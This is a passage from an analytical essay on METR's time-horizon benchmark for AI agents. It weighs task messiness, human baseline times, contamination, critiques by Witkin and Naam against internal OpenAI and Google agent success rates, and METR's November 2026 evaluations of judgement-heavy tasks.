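Outsiders took 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute issues, but less than 6 times as long on the 20-minute one. That would make sense if part of the time needed to learn a codebase is the same however long the issue takes. Six issues from SWE-bench Verified show a similar pattern. Four that annotators expected an engineer familiar with the code to fix in under 15 minutes took METR's outsiders 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, labelled as one to four hours, took outsiders two to three hours. Familiarity with the code may therefore matter a great deal for a quick chore and much less for a job of several days, although six issues can't establish this.

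Context and messiness need separate adjustments. METR's curves are based on how long a task takes an outsider, so a manager who knows an employee needs five minutes must first estimate how long a capable outsider would take, and only then consider messiness. The manager should not count an obstacle in full again as messiness if it already added to the outsider's time.

### Witkin's objections

Nathan Witkin, the critic who wanted METR to headline its results on the messier half of the tasks, doubts that any such adjustment can fix the benchmark. He argued in Transformer that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His criticism of its realism relies on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work and on the finding that no model scored above 30% on the messier half.

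Witkin's 30% figure is hard to interpret. Success on short, messy tasks rose by about 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40% by May 2025. The 30% must therefore include longer tasks, on which agents do badly anyway, or leave out the newest models. The messier half of the tasks also may not be the more realistic half, because a puzzle about a hidden function, with a penalty for every query, can easily get a higher messiness score than an ordinary data-conversion job.

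METR doesn't name Witkin in its January note, but it concedes much of his point by acknowledging that real tasks are messier, less clearly defined and richer in context. METR also explains that the problem is hard to fix because any task that code can score can become a training exercise, and AI companies train their models heavily on such exercises. To make automatically scored tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would need to build more realistic exercises than the companies do. METR defends the long-run rate of improvement in the note but doesn't claim to know any one model's horizon precisely.

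Witkin also objects to the human times. He estimates that each task had about three successful attempts, made by people recruited mainly through METR's professional network, and he thinks hourly pay encouraged them to work slowly. The bonuses weaken the objection about pay. Everyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that time. At the same hourly rate, a slower worker could earn more than the fastest only if the gap between their times was longer than the task's average time. But someone with no hope of being fastest could still earn more by working slowly, and the bonuses don't address the narrow recruitment.

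An independent reanalysis supports METR's distinction between the trend and the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 218 days per doubling, that would move the one-month forecast by about eight or nine months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might alter the trend.

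The January note does not answer Witkin's point about contamination, that models may have seen the tasks or solutions in training. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families in the 2025 paper, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Memorised answers would exaggerate the penalty for messiness if the public tasks are mostly tidy exercises, because they would raise success on tidy tasks, and would understate it if the public tasks are mostly real bugs with published fixes. METR's own code issues were not public before the test, and agents did about as well on them as expected from outsiders' completion times, which is slightly reassuring.

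### Naam's argument from company data

AI companies can measure agents on the work their own researchers need done. In a November 2026 post, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work.

Naam estimates benchmark time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR had measured, each five-point increase in the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He compares these estimates with success rates on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark-based estimates were roughly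 nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

Missing context could explain much of this gap. Naam accepts that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than METR's baseliners, and the ratios on METR's code issues were 5 to 18. A tenfold correction leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times. At the published slope, two to four extra messiness factors would account for the rest, so the company tasks would need scores of only about 5 to 7. Without the correction, they would need seven to ten extra factors, which would put their scores outside the range METR tested. Naam's levels are therefore compatible with METR's messiness result if the tenfold figure is about right, but nobody has timed outsiders on these tasks to check it.

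In its January note, which predates the post, METR rejects the reading of the graph that Naam attacks. METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand shorter tasks to an agent. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%, especially when errors are serious or hard to spot. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

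Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. This claim matters more for forecasting than his other one, because a widening gap would mean a slower trend rather than a fixed penalty.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update from which Naam took some of his data, reports rapid improvement on longer tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation shows how both accounts could be true. It fits a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

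| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly moves. The curve has become flatter because success improved proportionately more on the longest tasks. METR explained this side effect in its January note. Because each curve has only two parameters, better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

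The 80% figures in the table are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Direct data on short tasks would be better evidence, and if agents were unreliable on them, that would support Naam. Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

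The company figures also vary by type of work, in ways that a messiness score might not predict. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring has the highest rate even though it earns a messiness point for its changing environment, but the tasks may be shorter. Testing METR's slope against these rates would require the length of the tasks in each category.

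### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since started testing agents on work closer to what its critics had in mind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

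In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR had raised a related concern two weeks earlier while assessing how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before releasing the public version, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

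Agents can do poorly on expensive work even when it is tidy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Above that budget, the person is cheaper. Human improvements cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, six models had estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The contest would get few messiness points because it has a fixed goal and a measurable result, but it is difficult because an agent has to find an improvement beyond those in 78 earlier records.

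Megan Kinniment, whom the 2025 paper credits with the messiness experiments, is listed first among the update's contributors. But neither METR's summary of the update nor Newsroom America's account mentions messiness ratings, and it is unclear whether METR scored the new tasks on its sixteen factors. Rating the longer, open-ended tasks could show whether the line continues past a score of 8.

They might also show that the list omits something important. Under the published definitions, designing an evaluation could earn points for a real-life source, human scoring, unwritten standards, an incomplete scoring description and no way to check the result. Information seeking and novelty might bring the total to 7, within the range METR has already rated. Grading philosophical arguments might earn only two or three points, since nothing changes, runs out or breaks while the model reads. Yet models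 did worse than people at this grading, and no factor on the list measures how much judgement a task requires.
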